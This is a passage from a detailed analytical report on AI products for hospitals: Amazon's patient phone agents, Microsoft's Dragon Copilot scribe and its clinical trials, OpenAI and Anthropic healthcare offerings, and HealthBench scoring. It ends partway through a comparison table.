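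Next the agent finds her surgeon in the EHR's list of her care team, asks which days and times suit her, and offers her open slots. For specialist visits, it follows the hospital's triage rules, which might reserve certain slots for new patients. She picks Thursday at 5:30, and the agent books it and sends a confirmation. A more cautious hospital can have the agent only collect her preferences and leave the booking to staff.

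The agent transfers the call if the patient asks for a person, sounds frustrated, raises a medical concern or wants something it can't arrange. AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* gives the example of a patient who books a visit and then asks for wheelchair access in the exam room. The staff member who picks up sees a summary showing the appointment, the reason for the transfer and whether the agent has verified the caller, so the patient does not have to start again.

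Since November, a patient can also order a refill or reset her portal password in the same call without proving her identity again, according to *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026). Requests for controlled substances always go to a pharmacist.

The most dangerous mistake in such a call would be to miss an emergency. Suppose she mentions, while choosing a time, that her stools have been black since Sunday. That can be a sign of internal bleeding, and she takes a blood thinner. She would need to speak to a nurse that night, because an appointment on Thursday could be too late. Shafi said AWS uses fixed rules for some situations that require a person (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). A fixed rule should catch "chest pain" easily, but it is less likely to cover every symptom a caller might mention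 in passing. AWS does not appear to have published how often its agents miss an urgent problem, or how many calls they complete without a person.

### Permission to change the schedule

To book an appointment, the agent must be able to change the EHR's schedule, because the surgeon's time isn't reserved until the appointment is entered there. A read-only agent could tell the woman that Thursday at 5:30 was free, but another caller could take the slot before a clerk entered her name. At launch, Google's agent is read-only in Epic and Oracle Health.

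Amazon's agent can make only a narrow range of changes. AWS's *Epic EHR integration* lists the permissions that a hospital has to grant for verification and scheduling. Those that use the FHIR standard only let the agent look up information such as a patient's details or existing appointments. It makes changes through Epic's private interfaces, which have one function for cancelling an appointment and two for booking one. None of the listed permissions lets it edit a diagnosis, an allergy or a medication list. It is unclear what further permissions the new refill agent needs.

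The list has no separate function for moving an appointment, so the agent presumably books the new slot and then cancels the old one. That order would be safer, because a failed second step would leave the patient with two appointments, while the reverse order could leave her with none. Losing an appointment would be worse because Americans in large cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, according to a survey Kayser cites. A hospital can switch off cancellations and still let the agent make bookings.

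The agent also signs in to Epic with its own account. When a nurse uses Gemini, her permissions limit what it can open, but a caller has no staff account to limit the search this way. The agent's account must be able to look up any patient who might phone. If somebody passes the identity check in another person's name, Epic probably cannot detect it.

### One minute per call at UC San Diego

Nearly all the published results for the phone agents come from UC San Diego Health, a California health system that handles 3.2 million patient interactions a year. At the launch, Amazon said the product saved one minute per call there and moved 630 staff hours a week from verifying patients to helping them. It said the product also cut abandoned calls, in which the caller hangs up before getting help, by 30%, and by up to 60% in some departments.

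The first two figures are inconsistent if the agent handles every interaction. A year of 3.2 million interactions is about 61,500 a week, and saving a minute on each would total roughly 1,026 hours. A saving of 630 hours implies about 37,800 calls a week, or 61% of the total. UC San Diego has dozens of contact centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Amazon Connect Health with AI agents to reduce administrative burden* (2026), and some may not use the agent yet, which could explain the difference. "Interactions" may also include messages or outgoing calls, which don't need the same check. Multiplying the minute by 3.2 million would overstate the saving by more than 60%.

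The 630 hours equal the work of about 16 full-time employees. An AWS spokesperson told Kayser that the average call takes four minutes, so a minute is a sizeable saving. Amazon's sales argument might lead a hospital to expect much more, because Amazon says staff at large health systems spend up to 80% of call time compiling data by hand, which would be more than three minutes of a four-minute call.

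Shorter calls should lead to fewer abandoned calls. If staff spend 80% of their time on four-minute calls, cutting each call to three minutes lowers that share to 60%, and the next caller is much more likely to find someone free. The 630 hours and the 30% are therefore probably not separate benefits, because the queue would grow again if the hospital used the hours for other work.

These are before-and-after figures from a customer, published by the company that sells the product. They are better evidence than the surveys behind many claims about time saved, because a phone system automatically records the length of every call. Based on these figures, the agent can probably verify callers at a large health system without causing long delays. The figures are much weaker evidence that the agent caused the whole improvement. UC San Diego may have hired staff or changed its phone menus in the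 same months, and calls vary with the season. It also has another AI tool that phones patients before colonoscopies to explain how to prepare (UC San Diego Health), which could reduce the number who call with questions.

The results also depend on how the hospital defines its measures. If it counts only the time staff spend on a call, a patient who talks to the agent for 90 seconds before reaching a clerk may save the clerk a minute, even though her whole call takes half a minute longer. A caller who hangs up on the agent may not count as an abandoned call. Amazon also did not give the starting abandonment rate, so a fall of 30% could be from 20% of calls to 14%, or from 3% to about 2%. The 60% figure is for the departments that improved most, and small departments can show large swings by chance.

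UC San Diego has dozens of contact centres, so it could test each new agent well by introducing it in half of them first and comparing the two groups for three months. This would be especially useful for scheduling, because the published hours come from verification. The spokesperson gave Kayser the same figures in November that Amazon had published in March.

The other named hospital customer is Temple Health in Philadelphia, which went live in June. The agent now verifies patients on thousands of calls each week, and Temple plans to add refills, password resets and general questions. AWS has not published any time savings for Temple.

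### Prices and connections

AWS's *Amazon Connect Health Pricing* listed charges in August for the two agents then generally available. Verification cost $0.15 per conversation, whether or not it succeeded. Ambient documentation cost $99 per user per month for up to 600 visits, and $0.036 per minute beyond that. For a family doctor with 250 visits a month, documentation would cost about 40 cents per visit. In AWS's examples, the EHR vendor pays this fee, so a practice may pay more after the vendor adds its margin.

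At the August price, 37,800 verifications a week would cost about $295,000 a year. Assuming a call-centre employee costs $25 an hour, the 630 hours saved each week would be worth about $819,000 a year. Verification therefore looks like good value even if it saves only half a minute per call, although these figures exclude setup and any other phone charges. AWS's price list did not yet cover scheduling, and a booking agent that passes half its calls to staff could be much poorer value.

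AWS has also made the product easier to adopt since the launch. In March, the phone agents ran as part of Amazon Connect, but a hospital can now keep its existing phone system and forward calls to them. The agents connect to Epic through a dedicated app. AWS and its partners connect them to other EHRs, including Cerner (now Oracle Health) and MEDITECH, which HCA uses. One partner, Redox, links more than 12,000 EHRs and other sources of clinical data.

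As of July, the phone agents spoke only English. Callers who speak Spanish or Vietnamese would still have to wait for a person, so a hospital should report waiting times by language as well as overall.

### One Medical as a test site

Amazon bought One Medical, a national chain of primary care clinics, in 2023. Kayser reported that Shafi told a panel at a Las Vegas conference in November that AWS engineers develop and test unfinished tools with One Medical's clinicians. This gives AWS an advantage over suppliers that have to persuade a hospital to let them watch visits. For example, a doctor who keeps deleting the same useless paragraph from her draft notes can tell the engineers directly.

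By March, One Medical had used ambient documentation in more than a million visits, and Amazon reported strong adoption and regular weekly use. One Medical planned to add medical coding during 2026, and TechTarget reports that it already has. A million visits is enough to reveal most technical faults and many rare mistakes if someone checks for them. Amazon has not published how many notes contained errors or how heavily doctors edited them.

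One Medical is also an easier setting than a hospital because its patients mostly come for routine primary care. Its experience is decent evidence that the scribe works in an ordinary office visit, but much weaker evidence that it works in a cancer clinic, where one visit may cover three drugs, two scans and a change of plan. Amazon owns both the clinics and the software, so One Medical's managers have reasons besides quality to use the product. The published One Medical figures do not cover the phone agents.

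## Microsoft Dragon Copilot

Dragon Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for doctors, nurses and radiologists. It is mainly an ambient scribe, like the Abridge and Commure products at Northwell and HCA. Researchers have tested scribes more thoroughly than any other kind of AI in this market. In a randomised trial at UCLA, doctors with Microsoft's scribe did not write notes significantly faster than doctors without one.

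Dragon Copilot grew out of Microsoft's purchase of Nuance, completed in 2022 for $19.7 billion including debt. Nuance made Dragon, the speech recognition software that many doctors already used to dictate their notes. Its newer product, Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX), recorded the visit and produced the note from the conversation, so the doctor didn't have to compose it. In the early years, people checked each draft before the doctor saw it, which could take hours. A later version, DAX Copilot, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft the note immediately after the visit, according to *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?*. In March 2025, Microsoft merged DAX Copilot with its dictation product, Dragon Medical One, and named the result Dragon Copilot.

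### From conversation to note

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how emergency doctors at Stanford use DAX Copilot, an AI scribe they can run from Epic's phone app. The doctor starts a recording and talks to the patient as usual. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a language model picks out the medical content. Within minutes after the recording ends, a draft appears in four parts of the note: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The note also includes a statement that the doctor told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the draft.

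Suppose the woman with the painful knee tells her surgeon that stairs are the worst part, that her grandson has just started school, and that she stopped taking ibuprofen when her cardiologist prescribed apixaban. The scribe should put the stairs and the two drugs in the history and leave out the grandson. The surgeon then examines the knee and feels that it stops ten degrees short of straight. Unless the surgeon says so aloud, the scribe cannot record this, and someone has to type it in.

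Scribes and chart-reading agents therefore tend to miss different things, and a hospital could sensibly use both. A scribe will leave out the apixaban if the woman forgets to mention it, whereas Gemini can miss it if it doesn't find the cardiologist's note.

### The March 2026 release

Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* (2026) describes a release that extends Dragon Copilot well beyond writing notes. Hospitals that also use Microsoft 365 Copilot can now let clinicians search their emails, files, meetings and chats from inside Dragon Copilot. For example, the hospital's rule on when to stop apixaban before surgery might be in a policy file, with a correction in last week's email from the anaesthetists, and a search of the chart would find neither. But inboxes also contain a lot of outdated advice, so the surgeon needs to see the date and author of each result.

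Hospitals can also buy AI agents from other companies through Microsoft's online marketplace, and clinicians see the results in Dragon Copilot. The partners include Humata Health, which handles prior authorization, and Optum, which is also one of Google's launch customers. Regard, another partner, searches a patient's data for diagnoses that belong in the note. Sentara Health is combining Regard with the scribe to find these diagnoses during the visit, and hopes to improve care and revenue. The caution about Amazon's prompts for past conditions also applies to Regard.

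A fourth partner, Canary Speech, analyses patients' voices for signs of illness. Microsoft (2025) states that Dragon Copilot is not intended as a medical device, but that would not determine whether a partner's agent is one. Software that looks for patterns in a recorded voice may well fail the first of the FDA's four criteria.

The nursing version dates from October 2025. Nurses spend much of their documentation time on flowsheets, tables of repeated observations such as pain scores and fluid intake. The software drafts flowsheet entries from what the nurse and patient say at the bedside, and the nurse reviews them before filing them in the EHR. The March release covered all the flowsheet templates for medical-surgical units (a hospital's general wards) and the insertion and removal of lines, drains and airways. Bruce (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Microsoft tests Dragon Copilot nursing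 AI beyond med-surg units*, that Microsoft had since begun testing the software in other kinds of unit. Microsoft is also adding a simulation mode in which nurses practise on synthetic patients.

For radiologists, Dragon Copilot summarises a patient's earlier reports and works alongside PowerScribe One, Microsoft's software for writing scan reports. This version was still in preview in the US in March.

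The scribe can follow conversations in 58 languages and writes the note in the country's main language. This is an advantage in American cities. Amazon's phone agents, by contrast, spoke only English in July.

### Microsoft's 100,000 clinicians

In March, Microsoft said that more than 100,000 clinicians "rely on Dragon Copilot as part of their daily practice", but it did not define this further. The number could include nurses, and doctors who moved from Dragon Medical One and still mostly dictate. It doesn't measure how many visits the scribe recorded.

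Microsoft said these clinicians care for "millions of patients every month" with the software's support. Two million patients a month would be 20 per clinician, and nine million would be 90. A doctor who sees 50 patients a week sees about 200 a month, so if the total is below ten million, the average clinician probably uses Dragon Copilot for fewer than half of her patients. That would be normal for an AI scribe, and the user base would still be very large compared with anything Google has announced for Gemini for healthcare.

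### Starting from the visit or from the records

Microsoft is adding other sources to a tool that doctors already use in nearly every visit, while Google started with the scattered records and asks staff to bring tasks to its agent. Microsoft's approach makes adoption easier because a doctor who has dictated into Dragon for ten years can keep her voice commands and templates.

Dragon Copilot can also put text into the EHR once a clinician has approved it, whereas Gemini's users have to enter changes themselves. This saves typing, but a clinician who approves text carelessly can let a scribe's error into the permanent record.

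The weakness of Microsoft's approach is that much administrative work happens away from the visit. Clerks who check insurance benefits and reviewers at insurers have no conversation to record. Three of Google's five skills are for these workers, while a Microsoft customer has to find a suitable partner agent and probably pay extra for it. In its announcement, Microsoft also promises to bring together information from different systems but doesn't explain whether the assistant can search another hospital's charts. Microsoft's scribe also has to work inside EHRs whose makers may be rivals, since Epic now sells its own scribe.

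### The UCLA trial

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The table shows how each scribe group's results differed from the control group's, except in the first and last rows. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

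| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time spent writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Task load, from 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, from 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

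In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the Nabla group's average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds, so only about 23 seconds of the drop were due to Nabla. Over 20 notes a day, that saves a little under eight minutes.

DAX saved an estimated four or five seconds per note, but the true effect could have been anything from about 25 seconds saved to 15 seconds lost. When Microsoft launched Dragon Copilot in 2025, it advertised a saving of five minutes per visit, based on clinicians' own reports. Before the trial, UCLA's physicians spent less than five minutes writing an average note. Microsoft's figure may include other work, and UCLA's estimate of the time saved includes the two-thirds of visits in which nobody used DAX. Even if the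 whole effect came from the other third, the top of the range would be a saving of about 75 seconds for each of those visits.

*A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the preprint of the trial, directly compares the two products and reports that Nabla users' note time fell by 7.8% relative to DAX users'. This is too little evidence to conclude that Nabla is clearly the better product, because the confidence interval only just excludes zero and the trial took place at one academic centre, with a version of DAX that is now two years old.

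In a survey, the physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both scribes. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. A wrong pronoun could attribute someone else's drugs to the patient, for example if the knee patient's husband is in the room and mentions his own heart tablets. The researchers also recorded one mild patient safety event.

### The Wisconsin trial

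The University of Wisconsin tested Abridge's scribe, not Microsoft's, and got better results. Researchers randomly assigned 66 doctors and other practitioners to three groups that started using it at different times, so they could compare each person with their own earlier weeks and with colleagues who were still waiting.

According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, rose by 0.14 points, too little to count as meaningful. Time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day.

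UW Health reported a saving of 30 minutes a day in documentation time in its press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. It may have confused this with a different result, a half-hour fall in work outside scheduled hours, which is much less reliable than the documentation saving. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the trial, Afshar and Baumann (2026) showed that the half-hour fall shrank to 0.19 hours, about 11 minutes, and lost statistical significance once they removed the top 3% of observations. The documentation saving held up when they removed the most extreme values.

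Greater use probably explains part of the difference from UCLA. Wisconsin's median practitioner used the scribe for 71% of notes, about twice the rate at UCLA. Participants also had to be willing to use the technology and see at least 20 patients a week, so they had more to gain than a typical doctor.

The Wisconsin team also scored 7,966 notes for quality, apparently with an AI judge. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, and their lowest average was 3.97, for combining information. A few dangerous notes among thousands would barely change these averages. Professional coders separately checked 6,110 notes and found that billing diagnoses matched the documentation better in notes written with the scribe (6.87 out of 10) than in the others (5.94).

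### Studies from 2026

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, compared 1,809 clinicians at five US hospitals who received a scribe (DAX Copilot, Abridge or Ambience) with 6,772 who did not. Scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, so a doctor who sees patients for four hours a day would save about eight minutes. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. The study was not randomised, and at four of the five hospitals clinicians chose whether to sign up.

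Those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes. Only 577 of the 1,809 are known to have used it that often, though usage data was missing for 452. Heavier use may explain the larger saving, but the heavy users may also have used the scribe more because it suited their kind of visit. A hospital therefore can't assume that pushing everyone else to use it as often would save them as much time.

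In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke try two unnamed scribes in random order. One saved about three minutes a day more than the other, and clinicians were more satisfied with it. Burnout scores fell with both, but the trial had no group without a scribe, so it doesn't show how much either one helped.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a smaller study without randomisation, found a large gap between clinicians' estimates of time saved and the EHR logs. Most participants reported saving hours of work a week outside clinic. The logs showed an average of 13.6 minutes a day less on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and only among heavier users, the one group the figure covers. Symptoms of burnout did not change significantly.

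Simulations can also overstate how much time a scribe saves. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation from 36.3% of a simulated visit to 11.2%, a fall of 69%. Doctors in real clinics already have shortcuts, so a scribe has less time to save. About 85% of Wisconsin's participants used note templates before they got the scribe.

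In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that blinded raters scored the human notes higher. Some of the recordings were difficult, with accented speech, background noise and face masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The vendors were not disclosed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's scribe was included. The human note takers also had an easier job than a doctor writing her twentieth note at the end of the day.

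*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies of scribes and classes only two, including the UCLA trial, as randomised. Its pooled estimate shows less documentation time with scribes, but the confidence interval runs from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Burnout improved on average, but the results varied so much that another hospital adopting a scribe could see no improvement.

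### Why clinicians like a tool that saves little time

UCLA's DAX users saved almost no measurable time but reported a lower task load and less exhaustion than the control group. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may value moving time from documentation to other work, such as test results and patients' messages, even if they spend nearly as long in the EHR. That seems plausible, and correcting a draft is also less tiring than writing a note from scratch. A doctor who isn't typing can also look at the patient. In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann interviewed 10 of the participants, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the scribe.

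This evidence is weaker than the time logs. Doctors know whether they have a scribe, and those who volunteered for one may rate it generously. The 10 people interviewed used the scribe for most of their visits. Surveys without a control group are weaker still. At Emory Healthcare, the share of clinicians who said documentation had a positive effect on their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%, according to *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*. But only 11% of the 557 users, or about 60 people, answered the later survey, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note taking technology* (2025). The rise was therefore from roughly one person to 20, and clinicians who had stopped using the scribe were probably less likely to reply.

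Still, scribes made the work feel lighter in both randomised comparisons with ordinary practice, and a hospital may reasonably pay for that, since replacing one doctor who quits costs far more than a year of software. A hospital that buys scribes for this reason should measure resignations and exhaustion, rather than justify the purchase with time savings that may not appear in its own logs.

Direct financial gains look small in the five-hospital study, where AI scribes were associated with about $167 more revenue per clinician per month. This is more than the $99 a month that Amazon charges for its scribe, but the money comes from insurers and patients. UW Health found a larger saving in using fewer human scribes. Since adopting Abridge, it has cut the number of practitioners who use a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each practitioner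 who gave one up. Some of them may now spend longer on notes than before. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises an older study of two emergency departments in which human scribes cut documentation time by 36%.

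## OpenAI for Healthcare and Claude for Healthcare

OpenAI and Anthropic develop language models, and many companies that sell AI to hospitals build their products on these models. Microsoft's scribe, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4. In January 2026, ten months before Google's launch, both companies began selling healthcare products under their own names, within days of each other. OpenAI for Healthcare started as a chat tool for hospital staff and model access for developers. Claude for Healthcare, named after Anthropic's model, started as a set of connections to government databases, plus instructions for handling insurance requests.

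### ChatGPT for Healthcare at launch

ChatGPT for Healthcare is a version of ChatGPT for hospital clinicians, administrators and researchers. Its main feature at launch was medical evidence search. According to OpenAI, it answers a doctor's question by searching research papers, public health guidance and clinical guidelines, and gives the title, journal and date of each source. A surgeon who asks how long before a knee replacement a patient should stop taking apixaban can then see whether the advice is from 2017 or 2025.

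A citation helps only if the source exists and supports the answer. Fierce Healthcare noted that OpenAI's press release mentioned no safeguards against invented sources. Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026) cautioned that clinicians would have to watch for inaccurate advice and protect patients' privacy.

The hospital can also connect Microsoft SharePoint, where many organisations keep their documents, so that answers reflect its own policies. For example, the surgeon's hospital may want patients to stop apixaban a day earlier than the national guideline recommends. By June, OpenAI also offered a connection to Outlook and let hospitals add their own sources through MCP.

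Staff can share templates for common tasks such as discharge summaries, clinical letters and prior authorization requests. These templates serve some of the same purposes as skills in Google's product. However, in January ChatGPT for Healthcare had no ready-made link to an EHR, so someone had to supply the patient's information. Administrators control access, and can keep audit logs and hold their own encryption keys. OpenAI signs a BAA with the hospital and does not train its models on the content.

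Developers use a separate interface, the OpenAI API, to have their own software send text to a model and get a reply. Eligible companies can get a BAA for it too. Abridge, whose scribe Northwell and Highmark use, is an API customer, so OpenAI can earn money from a hospital that has never bought ChatGPT.

OpenAI named eight organisations as the first to introduce ChatGPT for Healthcare: HCA Healthcare, AdventHealth, Cedars-Sinai, Baylor Scott & White Health, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, Boston Children's Hospital and Stanford Medicine Children's Health. Boston Children's had already built its own tool on OpenAI's models and saw the new product as a way to reach more staff.

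### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI supported the launch with results from HealthBench, a medical conversation test it had published in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. OpenAI generated most of them with language models, and physicians wrote others while trying to make a model fail. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the grading criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points.

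The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose the woman with the painful knee asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her apixaban. The criteria below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
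|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as acetaminophen | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | No | Yes |
| States that an occasional high dose is fine | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 15/20 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |

Reply B contains advice that could put her in hospital but still scores 60%. OpenAI then averages the scores, so a model's overall result doesn't show how many of its replies were dangerous.

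HealthBench also leaves out most of what Google sells. It does not test whether a model can find a cardiologist's note in a 300-page chart or fill in an insurer's form, and it does not measure whether patients get better. Another model grades the answers, and physicians disagree with one another about what a good answer contains.

At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 with its earlier models and rival models on a subset of HealthBench that it had picked, covering difficult tasks for health professionals. GPT-5.2 scored highest, but OpenAI warned readers not to treat the scores as percentage accuracy. GPT-5.2 also beat the human baseline for every healthcare role in GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from paid jobs. OpenAI has since moved to GPT-6 models, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

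OpenAI also cited a study with real patients at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. An OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. In nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though patients did not report significantly better recoveries. The study is good evidence that a model can catch clinicians' mistakes, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT for Healthcare, a different product that American hospitals use for different work.

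### The Epic connection

On 1 September, OpenAI introduced a connection to Epic, so staff no longer have to supply chart information themselves. A clinician can ask what has changed since the patient's last visit, and ChatGPT summarises the record and points to the relevant parts, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). Some hospitals can also put ChatGPT inside the Epic screen.

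The setup resembles that of Google's connector. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* tells hospitals to have their Epic team install OpenAI's app, try it in a test environment and then enter the address of their FHIR interface. According to OpenAI, each clinician signs in with her own Epic account, so the hospital can rely on the permissions it has already set. OpenAI does not offer the connection to people with individual accounts.

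The same day, OpenAI released a second plugin that searches nine public sources, including Medicare's coverage rules, drug labels, clinical trials and PubMed, the main index of medical research. It is read-only and does not access patient charts.

Physicians tested the chart connection on 27 tasks, such as preparing for a visit or reviewing medicines, and 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings were "safe". At the same rate, a hospital that produced 1,000 summaries a day would get about nine unsafe ones. This is compatible with the much higher error rates at Stanford, because a summary that names the wrong referring doctor is inaccurate but usually safe. OpenAI did not say whether the physicians read the whole chart before rating a summary. If they did not, they could easily have missed a medicine that the summary left out.

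UCSF was the pilot partner. Its chief executive said in September that the integration had "the potential" to reduce the time staff spend pulling information together, and that frontline teams were still checking it. He gave no measured results.

### Agents that click and type

On 16 November, six days after Google's launch, OpenAI announced agents that operate healthcare software through the screen, as a person does. Each agent looks at a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and looks at the result. It can therefore use an insurer's web portal even if the portal has no FHIR interface or other way for software to connect.

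OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI request, in which the insurer needs information that is already in the patient's record. For the knee patient, the agent could read her symptoms and earlier treatments in the EHR and enter them in the insurer's portal. Google's connectors would be more reliable where they exist, since a connector does not break when the insurer moves a button. But many insurers have no connector for their portals, and a hospital can't wait for all of them to build one.

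Screen control also removes a safeguard. Google's agent has read-only access to Epic, so Epic can block any change it attempts. If an agent works through the account of a nurse who is allowed to edit allergies, the EHR will probably accept the agent's edit as hers. A hospital could reduce this risk by giving the agent its own restricted account. OpenAI also lets hospitals require approvals, limit the agent's access and keep audit logs.

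*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's test tasks, in which the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver and a separate chart note. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned. A clinician needs to check the weight before approving the message, because children's doses depend on it and an old weight could produce the wrong dose even if the arithmetic is correct.

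Pennic reports a 99% safety rating for GPT-6 Astra, the stronger of the two models OpenAI tested, across 325 simulated tasks of this kind. If that means 99% of tasks were safe, about three were unsafe, and the true unsafe rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.7%. A clinic that gave the agent 100 messages a day could then expect between one unsafe result a week and nearly three a day. But Pennic also describes the 99% as the share of the model's actions that were safe. If 1% of actions were unsafe, independently of one another, about 18% of 20-action tasks would include at least one unsafe action. The first reading seems more likely because reviewers counted tasks, but a hospital should ask which one is correct.

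A safe agent may still fail to finish the job, since stopping halfway through a form harms nobody directly. The helpfulness ratings better reflect whether it finishes. Physicians rated the agent's work "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" in 93% of 646 assessments. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 46% of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in PhysicianBench in May, because PhysicianBench failed a model for missing any one checkpoint, whereas a physician may find a draft very helpful even though it needs a correction.

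OpenAI made the agents available immediately to hospitals and, through ChatGPT for Clinicians, to individual clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* dates that version to April, and it is free for eligible American clinicians. But OpenAI does not offer the Epic connection to individuals, so a doctor might try to have her own agent read the hospital's chart on her screen, without the hospital's approval or a BAA that covers it. Hospitals will need a rule about this, and preferably software that blocks it.

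### OpenAI's customers by December

In July, Sheba Medical Center in Israel became the first hospital outside the US to sign up with OpenAI (Pennic, 2026, *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI*). Cigna, CVS Health (which owns the insurer Aetna), and the scribe companies Abridge and Ambience are working with OpenAI on the screen-using agents. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes this work as testing, so it is too early to count the insurers as established users of the agents.

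OpenAI's September list of launch partners includes all of the original eight except Stanford Medicine Children's Health, which may have dropped the product or may not have agreed to be listed. HCA, which also works with Google, is still on the list.

The November release also added more than 20 plugins from other companies, including UpToDate, a medical reference that many doctors already use, and Redox, which also connects Amazon's agents to EHRs. By the end of the year, OpenAI's product, like Google's, covered charts, Medicare rules, insurers' portals and partners' tools. OpenAI does not appear to have published time savings or error rates from a hospital that uses ChatGPT for Healthcare.

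### Claude's connectors

Anthropic started with insurance and billing data. Claude for Healthcare had three new connectors in January, all to government sources.

The first connector searches Medicare's coverage database, which contains national rules and local ones. The companies that process Medicare claims in each region set the local rules, so a procedure may need different evidence in Texas and California. A model that answered from memory could easily give the rule for the wrong state, or last year's version. The knee patient is 61 and has insurance through her employer, so this connector would not settle whether her MRI is covered. Someone would have to give Claude the insurer's own policy.

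The second looks up codes in ICD-10, the classification of diagnoses and procedures that American hospitals use for billing. The code for arthritis is M17.11 in the right knee and M17.12 in the left, and an insurer may reject a claim for surgery on one knee if it has the code for the other. A lookup can catch a code that doesn't exist, but someone still has to check that the code matches the knee the surgeon examined.

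The third searches the national registry of healthcare providers, which lists an identification number for each doctor and organisation. It can confirm that the number on a claim belongs to the surgeon, but not whether the surgeon is in the patient's insurance network.

None of the three reads a patient's chart. Organisations covered by HIPAA could use Claude's enterprise version with patient data, but they had to supply the records themselves or build a link to them.

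### Claude's two skills

One of the two skills Anthropic released in January helps build that link. It gives Claude instructions for FHIR development, so that a hospital's software team can connect systems faster and with fewer mistakes.

The other is a sample skill for reviewing prior authorization requests. Claude finds the coverage requirements, compares them with the patient's records, and proposes a decision with supporting material for the insurer to review. Anthropic calls the skill a template and expects each organisation to adapt it to its own policies.

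Claude proposes a decision, while accounts of Google's skill describe Gemini only as comparing a request with the policy and linking to the documents. If Claude proposes refusing the knee replacement because the patient did only 10 of the 12 weeks of therapy, the physician starts from a refusal and has to find a reason to overturn it. Proposing a refusal could also breach the Texas law on automated denials. A cautious insurer could change the template so that Claude proposes only approvals and passes on all other requests without a recommendation.

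Anthropic made the connectors and skills available to all paying Claude subscribers, including individuals, so they are easy to try. A billing clerk, for example, can look up a Medicare rule with an ordinary subscription and without entering patient data. She should not paste in a chart unless her employer has arranged a BAA.

### The same design ten months later

Google's product in November had the same two building blocks under the same names. The table compares the launch versions.

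| | Claude for Healthcare, January 2026 | Gemini for healthcare, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare data | Connector to coverage rules | Connectors to Medicare datasets |
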